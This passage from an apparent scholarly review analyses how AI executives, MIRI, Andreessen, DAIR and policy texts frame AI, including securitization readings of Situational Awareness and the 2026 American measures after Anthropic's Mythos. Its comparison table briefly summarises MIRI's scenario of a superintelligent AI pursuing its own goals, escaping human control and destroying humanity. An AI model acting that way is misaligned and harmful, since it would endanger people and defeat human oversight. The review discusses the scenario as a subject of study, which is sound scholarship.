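At the level of social practice, the analyst would note that OpenAI needed a great deal of capital. On 2 October, nine days after the essay appeared, the company announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. A history in which spending has paid off, and more spending will pay off again, suits a company that needs investment. An analyst would need drafts, interviews or pitch documents, not just these dates, to show that Altman wrote for investors or that the essay moved any of them. The sentence may also be correct even though it suits OpenAI, since deep learning did work, and much better than most researchers had expected.

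### How a vision is supposed to attract money

For the third level, analysts of AI texts often draw on two bodies of work in STS. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the idea of the sociotechnical imaginary by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev quote Jasanoff's later definition: "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people expect to reach through science and technology. This definition excludes one engineer's hope (not collectively held), a fashionable idea that no organisation has adopted (not institutionally stabilized), and a confidential strategy paper (not publicly performed).

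The terms "desirable" and "institutionally stabilized" in the definition of a sociotechnical imaginary are both hard to apply to AI risk writing. Nobody desires extinction, so an analyst of MIRI's writing has to look for the imaginary in the proposed remedy, a world whose governments have agreed to stop advanced AI development. Jasanoff and Kim first applied the concept to states, whereas the best-known visions of AI come from companies. Barkett defends extending it to companies, arguing that a chief executive's essay can serve the same function as a government's science policy. Both present a future and settle, without much argument, who should be in charge of reaching it, although only a government can be voted out.

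The sociology of expectations deals with more specific promises. Mads Borup and three colleagues set out the field, whose central idea is a feedback loop, in a 2006 article. Somebody with standing predicts that a technology will soon achieve something. Investors, engineers and officials who believe the prediction, or think that others will, commit money, careers and political support. These commitments make the prediction more likely to come true, but they also create obligations, because investors want returns and ministers want something to show for their announcements. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach found such a "lock-in" in the national AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany.

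Alternative approaches to AI development can lose out materially, since money a laboratory spends on one project is unavailable for another. Barkett is more interested in how alternatives drop out of people's thinking, which he calls foreclosure. Altman, for example, presents AI as the stage of history that follows the Industrial Age. This makes anyone who proposes a different course, such as slower or publicly run development, seem behind the times, even though Altman does not argue against those options.

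Budgets and hiring records would show whether the material effect occurs. It is harder to show that the two essays stop people from considering alternatives, and the public debate gives some reason to doubt that they do. The pause letter of March 2023 had already publicized the idea of a halt widely in newspapers, and MIRI still campaigns for one. Barkett describes the essays as attempts to fix a vision of the future and leaves open whether they succeeded.

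The loop also makes cause and effect difficult to separate. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, notes that global funding for AI passed $100 billion in 2024 and treats the rush of investment as a probable cause of executives' optimism. A sociologist of expectations would look for evidence that the optimism attracted the investment. Both may be right, and an analyst would need to compare the dates of investments and texts to find out how much each contributed.

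### Position or personality?

Barkett's larger claim is that executives write as they do because of the position their companies occupy. He compares Altman's essay with *Machines of Loving Grace*, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the following month. It is about ten times as long and far more hedged. The two companies compete, and their leaders have different reputations on risk, so Barkett looks for what the essays share in spite of this. He finds four rhetorical operations:

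- Self-exemption: the writer disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei complains of AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, and goes on to predict a doubling of the human lifespan.
- Teleological naturalization: the writer presents AI as the next step in a history already under way. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Intelligence Age in two sentences, and Amodei writes that humanity was already heading towards democracy and that AI can speed up the journey.
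- Qualified acknowledgment: the writer concedes a danger and then carries on as before. Altman grants that jobs will change, but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do".
- Implicit indispensability: the writer describes a future that only companies like his own can deliver, and leaves out competitors, revenue and investors.

He argues that two such different rivals would have written less similar essays if personality or marketing strategy explained them. He accepts that imitation and shared market pressures may have contributed, but thinks they cannot be the whole explanation.

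Altman's and Amodei's essays are less alike than they first appear. As evidence of self-exemption in Altman, Barkett cites a sentence in which he admits that AI "will not be an entirely positive story" before turning to the tremendous upside. That sentence concedes risk, so it belongs under qualified acknowledgment, and it contains nothing like Amodei's attack on prophets. On a stricter coding, the essays share three operations.

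Two essays also cannot show whether position or something else explains their similarities. Barkett sensibly chose texts of the same genre so that differences of genre would not distort the comparison, but the shared genre may be what makes them alike. The two men also share a professional background, since Amodei worked at OpenAI for several years before leaving to found Anthropic. The main gap in the design is the lack of a contrasting case, though Barkett calls this lack informative and writes that no other company is in quite the same position. To show that position matters, he would need people outside it who write differently, and people inside it who write the same way on different occasions.

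Pérez-Urbina defined an "AI executive elite" of 19 people: leaders of the largest AI companies and of Nvidia, partners in venture capital firms that had backed OpenAI or Anthropic, and Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. He found 32 texts by this group of at least 750 words published since 2017, and kept two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. He excluded Musk and Demis Hassabis because they had published nothing eligible.

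He was looking for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to complex social problems. He labelled individual sentences with codes. Twelve codes mark elements of the doctrine, such as the belief that technology drives progress, and each has an opposite for sentences that contradict it. Ten more mark ways of responding to a concern about AI, from admitting it to dismissing it. He converted the counts to rates per thousand words, gave some codes double weight, and added them up into a "pro" total and an "anti" total. Two scores follow:

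adherence = pro − anti

balance = the smaller total ÷ (pro + anti)

In his example, a text of 2,000 words has six sentences that present technology as the engine of progress and four that put efficiency first, or 3 and 2 per thousand words. The progress code counts double, so together they contribute 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8. If the author's responses to concerns add 2, the pro total is 10. With an anti total of 5, adherence is 5 and balance is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33. A balance of 0 means the text is entirely one-sided, and 0.5 means the two sides are equal.

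Pérez-Urbina used the scores to choose passages for close reading. He found that ten of the fourteen texts combine a near-utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. Altman and Amodei wrote only four of the fourteen, so at least six of those ten came from people who run neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. This part of the pattern extends well beyond the position Barkett describes, to investors and the heads of much older companies.

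The same person can also write very differently while holding the same job. The text most critical of the doctrine is Amodei's prepared remarks for the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, which told governments how Anthropic would tie its safeguards to its models' abilities. A year later he wrote *Machines of Loving Grace*, about the benefits of AI. The difference in occasion and subject explains more of the contrast than his job could. Altman's two texts, written months apart in 2024, move from moderate to extreme enthusiasm. Barkett could reply that his four operations are compatible with many shades of opinion, but he would still have to find them in the summit remarks.

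The scores are less useful for showing change over time. Pérez-Urbina reports that five of the seven authors became more devoted to the doctrine and that opinions polarised after the launch of ChatGPT. But two texts per author are weak evidence of a trend, and he warns that differences between them may reflect the audience or venue. Ten of the fourteen texts date from after the launch, so most of the extreme scores would probably come from that period even if opinions had not polarised.

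### One text for a movement

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare three camps, using one text to represent each. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) represents those who fear extinction. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, represents accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) (2022) represents scholars who focus on present harms such as surveillance and racial bias. They compare the texts on four dimensions, each with its own questions, such as who wins and who loses in the imagined future.

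| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Superintelligent AI pursues its own goals and destroys humanity | Technology and markets produce ever greater abundance | Marginalised communities shape technology and can refuse it |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and laboratories do not take the danger seriously | Entrepreneurs drive progress, and regulators obstruct it | Communities share in the design of research, and researchers pay them for their work |
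| Science and technology | AI takes over research and outruns human control | Technology can solve every material problem | Research is political, and the right choice is sometimes not to build |
| Human agency | Governments must act together, and soon | Free markets and builders should decide | Change has to come from the grassroots |

The three texts differ on almost everything in the table, but Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three are deterministic. They say each writer presents the future as fixed unless people adopt that writer's remedy: an international "off switch", unregulated innovation or a redistribution of power over research.

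"Determinism" is the wrong word for a conditional prediction. A doctor who tells a patient that an infection will be fatal without antibiotics says so because the patient can still act. By Oldenburg and Papyshev's standard, nearly every argument for urgent action would be determinist. They are more convincing when they show how few routes to a good outcome each text allows. Andreessen dismisses regulation outright, and MIRI does not accept gradual safety improvements as a substitute for a halt. Whether that narrowness is a fault depends on whether other routes would work, and comparing texts cannot settle that.

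MIRI was chosen because it is the largest and oldest organisation devoted to extinction risk, but it is also one of the most pessimistic. Geoffrey Hinton belongs to the same camp but does not think catastrophe is nearly certain, and an analyst who chose one of his texts instead would have found far less talk of doom. The DAIR document has a different weakness. It describes how the institute wants to conduct research, so there was little reason for it to cover topics such as treaties between governments, and their absence is little evidence of what critical scholars think of them. Andreessen speaks for himself in his manifesto, though many accelerationists admire it.

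Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot and do not claim to cover every position. A single text can still represent a movement if the analyst shows that members cite it, sign it or repeat its arguments. Otherwise it is safer to read several texts from each camp, including some by people who disagree with one another, and report only what recurs.

### What seventy-five company documents leave out

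A larger corpus reduces the risk that one unrepresentative text will skew the analysis. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, read 75 documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They searched each company's website for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", took the top 25 results for each company, and removed duplicates and irrelevant pages. The final set contained 38 updates on policies and safety measures, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages.

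The researchers coded what the companies discuss under the heading of safety, with labels such as "Enforcement Limitations", and then how they discuss it, with labels such as "Cautious Innovation". Their main finding is that the companies write constantly about responsibility, which they divide among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but much less clearly about accountability, meaning who must answer for harm that has happened. For example, OpenAI's charter says that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary has a legal duty to act in another's interest, but humanity has no obvious way to enforce that duty in court.

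De and colleagues also found that the companies establish their authority by naming expert committees and by arguing that only those at the frontier can guide the technology. They present safety as a process that never ends, partly because laboratory tests cannot reveal everything users will do. They ask for regulation, but with conditions, such as Anthropic's wish that it be "as surgical as possible".

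The finding about accountability depends on where the researchers looked. Companies usually deal with liability in contracts, insurance policies and court filings, and a search for pages about safety would miss most of these. Silence in 75 public documents is therefore weak evidence that a company has no answer. The corpus also contains stronger evidence, in the form of an explicit position on who should pay. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law for AI, and to do so only after thorough research had shown that existing law had failed.

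De and colleagues also set no date limit on their search. They read OpenAI's charter from 2018, when the company was a small nonprofit laboratory, alongside pages about products with a hundred million users. They recommend that later studies follow the companies' language over time.

Anthropic compares the testing of AI with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and test flights for new aircraft. De and colleagues think that such comparisons help to legitimise the companies' authority. They can also be read as support for outside control, since outside regulators license reactors and certify aircraft, and can order operators to shut down reactors or ground aircraft. A campaigner for strict controls could therefore use the same comparisons, and MIRI's supporters often point to nuclear weapons treaties.

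### Would another analyst agree?

Two studies disagree about Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett holds that its concessions make no real difference to its argument, and that Amodei reaches the same position as Altman. Pérez-Urbina places Altman's essay among the most one-sided in his corpus but treats Amodei's as an example of "benign techno-optimism", in which the author tempers great hopes by denying that progress is automatic and by proposing non-technical remedies.

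Amodei writes that simple moral intuitions lead towards democracy and the rule of law, "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". Barkett quotes this as evidence that Amodei presents history as having a destination. Another analyst could reasonably code it as a denial of inevitability. The words support both readings, and the choice depends on whether the analyst gives more weight to the tendency Amodei claims or to his qualification of it.

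Researchers can limit such disagreements by having two people code the same material separately. De and a co-author each coded five random documents per company, revised their codebook, and repeated this twice, after which De coded the whole set alone. They did not report how often they had agreed, although standard measures of agreement between coders exist. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina each worked alone and reported no second coder. Pérez-Urbina did publish his codes and weights, so others can identify the specific choices they disagree with.

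Pérez-Urbina's weights are open to some objection. If the progress code in his example counted once instead of twice, and the other figures stayed the same, adherence would fall from 5 to 2. He also gives double weight to any technical solution to a concern about AI, as a sign of devotion to the doctrine. A researcher who proposed a better method for detecting deception in language models would raise the score, whether or not the method worked. The doctrine is excessive trust in technology, but the codes measure only how much trust an author expresses. Pérez-Urbina has to judge for himself that it is too much. Some other discourse analysts, using a framework from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, make that kind of judgement openly.

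Analysts also tend to count concessions against the people who make them, so executives look cunning when they admit danger as well as reckless when they deny it. Google once wrote that leaving certain contentious uses of AI to companies alone would be undemocratic. De and colleagues conclude that by treating these cases as exceptional, Google strengthened its claim to authority over all the others. Similarly, Pérez-Urbina finds that in 13 of his 14 texts the author admits a risk and then manages or explains it away in terms that favour technology. The fourteenth, Andreessen's manifesto, admits no risk at all.

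Concessions in company texts are sometimes tactical. A company can, for example, call for oversight in general while resisting specific measures. But calling a concession tactical means little unless the analyst says beforehand what a sincere one would look like. Barkett comes closest to this. He proposes that a real qualification should narrow the claims that follow it, introduce genuine alternatives or still hold at the end of the essay. Amodei passes at least part of this test. He lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of experiments and the need for data, and Barkett himself calls the list a real attempt to set bounds.

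### Readers

Barkett says the main limit of critical discourse analysis is that it can identify how a writer builds a text but cannot establish whether readers accept, resist or reinterpret it. He asks readers to take his claim that the essays stabilize a vision of the future as a description of what the essays are designed to do. Pérez-Urbina also declines to make claims about effects on the public. De and colleagues suggest sitting with users while they read company safety pages.

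Critics and admirers of such work both sometimes overlook these cautions. Admirers may take a finding of "foreclosure" to mean that the public can no longer imagine anything else. Janks showed that readers can interpret the same words and photograph differently. In the South African advertisement, a domestic worker wonders what will happen when baby Jay no longer needs her. South Africans who know the world of "maids and madams" are likely to assume that Jay is her employer's child and that she fears losing her job. Many of the Australians with whom Janks discussed the advertisement thought that Jay was the woman's own baby and that she was dreading the day her child grew up.

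## Risk texts as moves to make AI a security matter

Readers of a warning about AI may accept that the danger justifies secrecy, emergency powers or even war. Scholars of international relations study such cases as securitization, which means presenting an issue to an audience as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures.

### The theory

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its standard form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). An analyst who follows them looks for five things:

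- a speaker with enough standing for others to listen
- a threatened object, traditionally a state but sometimes a civilisation or all of humanity
- a threat to that object's survival
- an audience that can accept or reject the claim
- exceptional measures, such as detention without trial, that the audience would not normally tolerate

A speaker who puts these together has made only a "securitizing move". According to *Reconceptualizing the Audience in Securitization Theory*, the issue becomes a security issue once the audience accepts the move. Like Bloor's strong programme, securitization theory sets aside whether claims are true. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) point out in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* that calling an issue securitized does not imply that it endangers a state, only that somebody has persuasively portrayed it that way.

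A toy example comes from *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), an essay signed GideonF on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible. Suppose one country builds a coal power station near a border, and its smoke kills ten of the neighbour's citizens every year. Nobody would expect the neighbour to bomb it. If the first country instead fired a missile that killed five people, the neighbour might bomb the launch site. The number of deaths alone therefore does not determine what counts as a security matter. But a missile also shows hostile intent and may be followed by others, so the difference lies partly in the threats themselves.

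Wæver built the theory on J. L. Austin's account of speech acts, and scholars have long disagreed about which of Austin's kinds of speech act securitization is. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, describes two camps. The "philosophical" camp treats securitization as an illocutionary act, like a declaration of war, which changes people's rights and duties by convention. The "sociological" camp, whose best-known advocate is Thierry Balzacq, treats it as closer to a perlocutionary act, so a speaker's success depends on the audience's state of mind, the power of each side and the circumstances.

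Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde took circumstances into account by listing the speaker's social position among the conditions that help a move to work. But Wæver cares most about what a speech act adds to a situation. He fears that analysts who explain everything by context will leave nobody responsible for what was said. Such analysts may also argue in a circle, because after the event they can always pick out parts of the context that seem to have led up to it.

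Vuori sides with Wæver, although he thinks the philosophical camp must also consider context, because the same words can amount to different acts in different circumstances. His most useful advice is to keep the two kinds of effect separate. An analyst can work out what sort of act a speaker performed from the act and its conventions, but needs other evidence to learn whether it frightened or persuaded anyone. Vuori also separates audiences that offer moral support from audiences that can grant new powers. An essayist who wants government agencies to take on new duties has to persuade someone with the authority to impose them, such as a president, who can do so with a signature.

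### The case against *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. He argued that AI able to do knowledge work at or above human level could arrive by about 2027. He also argued that the American national security state would take over its development in a secret programme like the one that built the atomic bomb, which he called "the Project".

GideonF reads Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* as a securitizing move on behalf of a nation, counting 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Aschenbrenner writes that superintelligence "is a matter of national security, and the United States must win", which presents the nation as threatened and comes close to naming the measure needed to protect it. In GideonF's reading, the text presents China as the threat. A writer who saw humanity as threatened would normally present superintelligence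 itself as the enemy. Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly refers to the danger that AI poses to humanity, and three refer to an "existential race" with China. Aschenbrenner worries most that China or another adversary will steal the crucial model just before AI begins to improve itself very rapidly.

The counts fit this reading, but they are little evidence of Aschenbrenner's purpose. In the comments under the essay, Stephen Clare pointed out that Aschenbrenner wants an American lead to safeguard humanity's future. Another commenter quoted Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right. GideonF had anticipated this defence and thinks the motive makes no difference, because officials who accept the story will act the same way whatever Aschenbrenner hoped for.

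His prediction of harm comes from a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears at the University of Toronto. Sears examined ten issues that people had presented as threats to all humanity, from the control of atomic energy to biodiversity loss. Such appeals are known as macrosecuritization. Some partly succeeded, as with the ozone hole and biological weapons. In the failures, according to GideonF, the great powers came to see the issue as one of national survival and competed when they should have shown restraint.

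GideonF expects the same with AI and describes several ways it could happen. Once officials believe that national survival depends on leading in AI, a pause or a shared international project looks like surrender. Work becomes secret, and scientists who worry about safety lose influence, as some did after the Manhattan Project. Even a comfortable lead would not make a country cautious, because security establishments tend to imagine that they are still in a race. The United States kept building the atomic bomb after the Nazi programme had failed, and later feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Rivals might also attack before anyone finished building superintelligence if they believed it could defeat nuclear deterrence.

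Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a failure to get states to respond adequately to the danger, so such failure is dangerous by definition. But GideonF has to show that national stories caused the failures, which the history suggests but does not establish. States with strong reasons to compete might both tell such stories and refuse to cooperate, in which case changing the story would achieve little.

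### Does the criticism depend on whether Aschenbrenner is right?

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim "descriptive" in a passage quoted in *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*. GideonF answers that the narrative is performative instead, because it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. It can be both, since Aschenbrenner could help bring the Project about and still have predicted it correctly.

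GideonF mostly does not assess whether the technical forecast is true, whereas Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, directly disputes the assumptions behind the 2027 date. But GideonF does challenge other claims, including Aschenbrenner's one-phrase dismissal of a pause and his pessimism about international agreements. He also conceded in the comments that his argument would not convince someone who firmly believed that cooperation is very hard, controlling AI is fairly easy, and an American lead matters most for a good future. Whether *Situational Awareness* is dangerous therefore depends partly on whether those beliefs are true, which cannot be tested using securitization theory.

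Other commenters had the same problem. One, jacobjacob, agreed with much of Aschenbrenner's empirical analysis and was already planning around it, but felt that Aschenbrenner had written the work to make a prophecy come true. The passages jacobjacob objected to included suggestions that a small, clever circle had seen the future first and that the geopolitical outcome was inevitable. Joseph Miller replied that nearly all of these were empirical claims, and that anyone who thought them wrong should explain why.

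### Stories or incentives?

Clare mainly objected that GideonF had presented a choice between narratives and left out incentives. Aschenbrenner had argued that a treaty would be unstable because either side could break out of it and gain a decisive advantage. GideonF admitted he had missed this passage, but replied that the argument assumes a particular theory of how states behave, and that states which mainly want security might settle into a stable agreement. He added that predicting that cooperation will fail could help cause it to fail. Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation, but still wanted an argument that securitization is more dangerous on balance than trying to cooperate and possibly failing.

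Charlie Harrison went further and questioned the theory itself. GideonF had written that the material world affects how easily an issue can be securitized, but that the social construction of the issue is "decisive". Harrison thought military and economic incentives could matter at least as much as rhetoric about advanced AI. The thread contains no reply to him.

One of GideonF's examples supports Harrison. The Baruch plan was a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. GideonF blames its failure partly on national securitization, but he also notes that the United States already had the bomb and that the Soviet Union would not stop building one until the Americans gave theirs up. That incentive would have existed however anyone had described the bomb.

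### Twenty-five American texts

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for securitizing moves in a wider range of texts. They applied critical discourse analysis to 25 "speech acts" from American government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the news outlets CNN and the New York Times. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then recorded how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together.

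Some researchers distinguish two ways of making AI a security matter. In the threat-based version, a speaker identifies an enemy, stresses urgency and asks for exceptional measures. In the risk-based version, the speaker describes conditions that could lead to harm and asks for precautions, such as monitoring and wider safety margins. Both differ from ordinary politics, in which people weigh an issue against other goods.

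Government bodies differed widely. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3 per cent of all codings and "militarization" 1.6 per cent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3.3 and 10.7 per cent, and the commissioners referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells attribute such contrasts mainly to institutional mandates, and find the evidence for an effect of the party in power inconclusive. The two documents differ in institution, administration and year, so comparing them cannot separate these explanations.

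Scientists and technical organisations more often treated humanity as the threatened object. *Situational Awareness* was an exception. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify it as national and threat-based, much as GideonF does. They also classify the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement as threat-based, with humanity as its object. The threat-based label is doubtful here, because the signatories spoke of a "risk", identified no enemy and asked for no particular measure. The comparison with nuclear war makes the statement urgent, but it is still an incomplete move under the 1998 definition.

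Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are less worried than GideonF about appeals to the nation. A government that fears AI-assisted biological weapons may require safeguards that protect everyone. A government that wants to stop China from copying its best models may force companies to guard them better, which also keeps them from terrorists. They conclude that the choice of threatened object matters less than how speakers frame the threat and what governments do about it. They still prefer risk management within ordinary politics, because a permanent sense of emergency can help states expand their power. None of these arguments follows from the coding, which covers what speakers said but not how audiences responded.

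### The same word in three jurisdictions

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, ask what happens after governments have taken up the language of danger. They collected official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, dated 2023 to 2025, and turned each set into a network of words. A window of 15 words slides along the text, and two words are linked if they share a window more often than chance would predict. The strength of a link between words a and b is:

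NPMI(a, b) = log[p(a, b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −log p(a, b)

p(a) is the share of windows that contain a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both a and b. The score (normalised pointwise mutual information) is 0 if the words appear together as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they appear only together.

Guo and Zhang then identified the words with the most links, the words linked to other well-connected words, and the closest neighbours of "safety".

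| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most links | high risk | risk | *anquan* (safety or security) |
| Best connected to other central words | conformity assessment | education, employment, finance | generated content, labelling |
| Closest neighbour of "safety" | health (0.517) | robustness (0.383) | stability (0.242) |

They conclude that the three governments mean different things by "AI safety". European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to make reliable, and Chinese officials as infrastructure to keep stable. International agreement on "AI safety" may therefore conceal that the governments have no shared idea of what they are trying to make safe.

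The American result rests on little evidence. Guo and Zhang list 15 windows each for "robustness" and "reliability", the two closest neighbours of "safety" in the American texts. If the window moves one word at a time, as sliding windows usually do, each mention of a word falls into about 15 windows, so each of these words seems to occur only once. The European link is much better supported, since "health" appears in 975 windows, though "health and safety" is also a stock legal phrase. The fusion of safety and security in Chinese policy may partly reflect the language, because *anquan* ordinarily means both.

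Guo and Zhang assume that all three governments have securitized AI. Their method does not test this assumption, and much of what they describe, such as certifying products before sale, is ordinary regulation. They acknowledge that policy texts may differ from enforcement and that the patterns could change after 2025.

### The American measures of 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Concern about Anthropic's Mythos model triggered the order, according to *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* in Hürriyet Daily News. In April, an early version of Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier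 models* in Tom's Hardware.

Most of the theory's elements are easy to find. The threat was AI-assisted hacking, officials feared for national security and critical infrastructure, and the most important audience was the president. The exceptional measure is harder to identify, since companies take part voluntarily and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think even Biden's compulsory reporting of test results fits within normal politics, because drug and aircraft makers face similar duties. Secrecy is the main sign of something more unusual. The agencies must use a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify, and the White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

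The Commerce Department came closer to an exceptional measure on 12 June, when it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare that October called the overall result a de facto licensing system, although Trump had disclaimed licensing ten days before the withdrawal. But export controls are an established power, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite a 2019 prediction by Jade Leung that states would use them on AI developers. Anthropic was also already in conflict with the administration. Tom's Hardware reported that the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply chain risk and that Anthropic had sued. Hostility to the company, rather than a new fear of AI, could therefore explain part of the action.

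The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Three weeks earlier he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". This fits GideonF's distinction well, because Trump treated superintelligence as a matter for the intelligence services while rejecting the idea that humanity was in danger. Announcing a task force is not in itself an exceptional measure, though, and much depends on what powers the force receives.

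The making of the June order partly supports both GideonF and his critics. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly telephoned the president to warn that the order would slow innovation and hurt the United States in its race with China. The White House then abruptly pulled back, and the final order allowed 30 days of access instead of the 90 in an earlier draft. The race narrative weakened a safety measure, as GideonF predicted. But Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a struggle between national security concerns that favoured more oversight and fears that oversight would stifle innovation. The people worried about security got a review process, which is closer to what Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would expect.

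### Rhetoric or new capabilities?

The timing suggests that capabilities triggered the change of policy. *Situational Awareness* had been public for seven months when Trump returned to office in January 2025 and scrapped Biden's order on his first day. The policy changed a year and a half later, within about two months of the Mythos announcement. If Aschenbrenner's story had been enough, the government could have acted much sooner. *Situational Awareness* may still have prepared some officials to see Mythos as a matter of national security, but an analyst would need their testimony or papers to show this.

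The form of the response is a separate question. Nothing in Guo and Zhang's American network, which centres on education, employment and finance, suggests that the National Security Agency would take a leading role in 2026. A model that excels at hacking is an obvious reason to involve the agency, so capabilities may also explain part of the response's form. They less easily explain why the government kept the framework secret.

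Officials also learn about a model's capabilities partly from what its developer says. Anthropic announced what Mythos could do and withheld it from the public, and on the philosophical reading a company that does this may itself be making a securitizing move. To separate the effect of the warning from that of the capability, an analyst could compare Mythos with a similarly capable system whose developer raised less alarm. If officials responded equally to both, the capability probably mattered more than the warning. An analyst could also compare governments that saw the same test results but took different measures. These governments must have differed in something else, such as their institutions, their rivalries or the stories their officials believed.

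Drafts and internal memos would be the most direct evidence. Tom's Hardware reported that the administration had been considering reviewing models before release since at least the spring. A draft from before officials knew about Mythos would show that the model did not start the process, and the documents officials cited would show whether they relied on test results, intelligence about China or essays like Aschenbrenner's. If the government tightened its controls even after defenders had fixed the weaknesses that Mythos exposed, new capabilities would be a less convincing explanation for those controls. Outsiders will struggle to judge this while the benchmark remains classified.

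## Studies of the communities that write about AI risk

Besides reading finished texts closely, sociologists can also study the people who write them, asking where they meet, who pays them, how they check one another's work and which arguments they take seriously. Most research of this kind on AI risk draws on two concepts, which authors often conflate.

The American political scientist Peter Haas gave the term "epistemic community" its standard meaning in 1992, to explain why governments with different interests sometimes agree on a technical problem. In one of his cases, marine scientists and ecologists around the Mediterranean persuaded their governments to limit pollution. Haas defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. This definition distinguishes epistemic communities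 from pressure groups, which may lack shared standards of evidence, and from scientific disciplines, which may have no shared policy goal.

Karin Knorr Cetina, an Austrian sociologist, was more interested in how people produce knowledge than in how they influence governments. For *Epistemic Cultures* (1999), she spent years observing particle physicists and molecular biologists at work. An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a field comes to know things, and these two cultures differed greatly although both fields were successful. The physicists worked in very large teams and spent much of their time finding out how their own detector could produce misleading results. The biologists mostly ran separate experiments, and when one failed they tended to vary the procedure until it worked instead of finding out why it had failed.

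Texts about AI risk rarely record the practices that produced them. An author who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent does not usually explain whether she calculated the figure, took it from a forecasting site or chose a number that her colleagues would find sensible. To find out, researchers have to watch people at work, interview them or read the discussions that came before the text.

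### Four sites of the AI safety community

The best-known study of this kind is "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety", by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton University. It appeared in 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. Ahmed and her colleagues studied how people develop and maintain the AI safety community through social, intellectual and organisational practices. They trace the community to overlapping groups, chiefly effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and longtermists, who give great weight to the welfare of people in the distant future.

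In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed explains how the project began. As a graduate student at Berkeley, she kept meeting a close-knit group of people interested in AI risk at AI events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving them large sums through his FTX Future Fund, and she wanted to see how the money would affect the community. She asked her co-authors what the study would be worth if the community had dissolved by 2023. The fund closed after FTX went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

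Ahmed said on *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink that the team started by looking at the Future Fund. Many recruits had studied computer science, mathematics, physics or philosophy, and had read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The team then concentrated on four sites where members meet or produce knowledge. Ahmed presented these sites to an audience of safety researchers and their critics at Stanford in November 2023. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) summarises her talk.

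Online forums and career advice are one site of study. Members post on LessWrong and on the more selective AI Alignment Forum, where moderators decide who is expert enough to contribute, so the forum works partly like a journal. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours recommends careers and ranks the world's problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness, meaning how little effort others devote to them. A student who follows its advice into AI safety accepts both a moral view, that people should choose work by how much good it does, and factual claims about how large the danger is and how many people already work on it. *Now what why field builders need more skin in the game*, a LessWrong post, describes a "classic EA pyramid scheme argument", in which anyone who brings two similar people into the field has doubled their impact. Its objection is that if everyone acted on this argument, nobody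 would be left to do the research.

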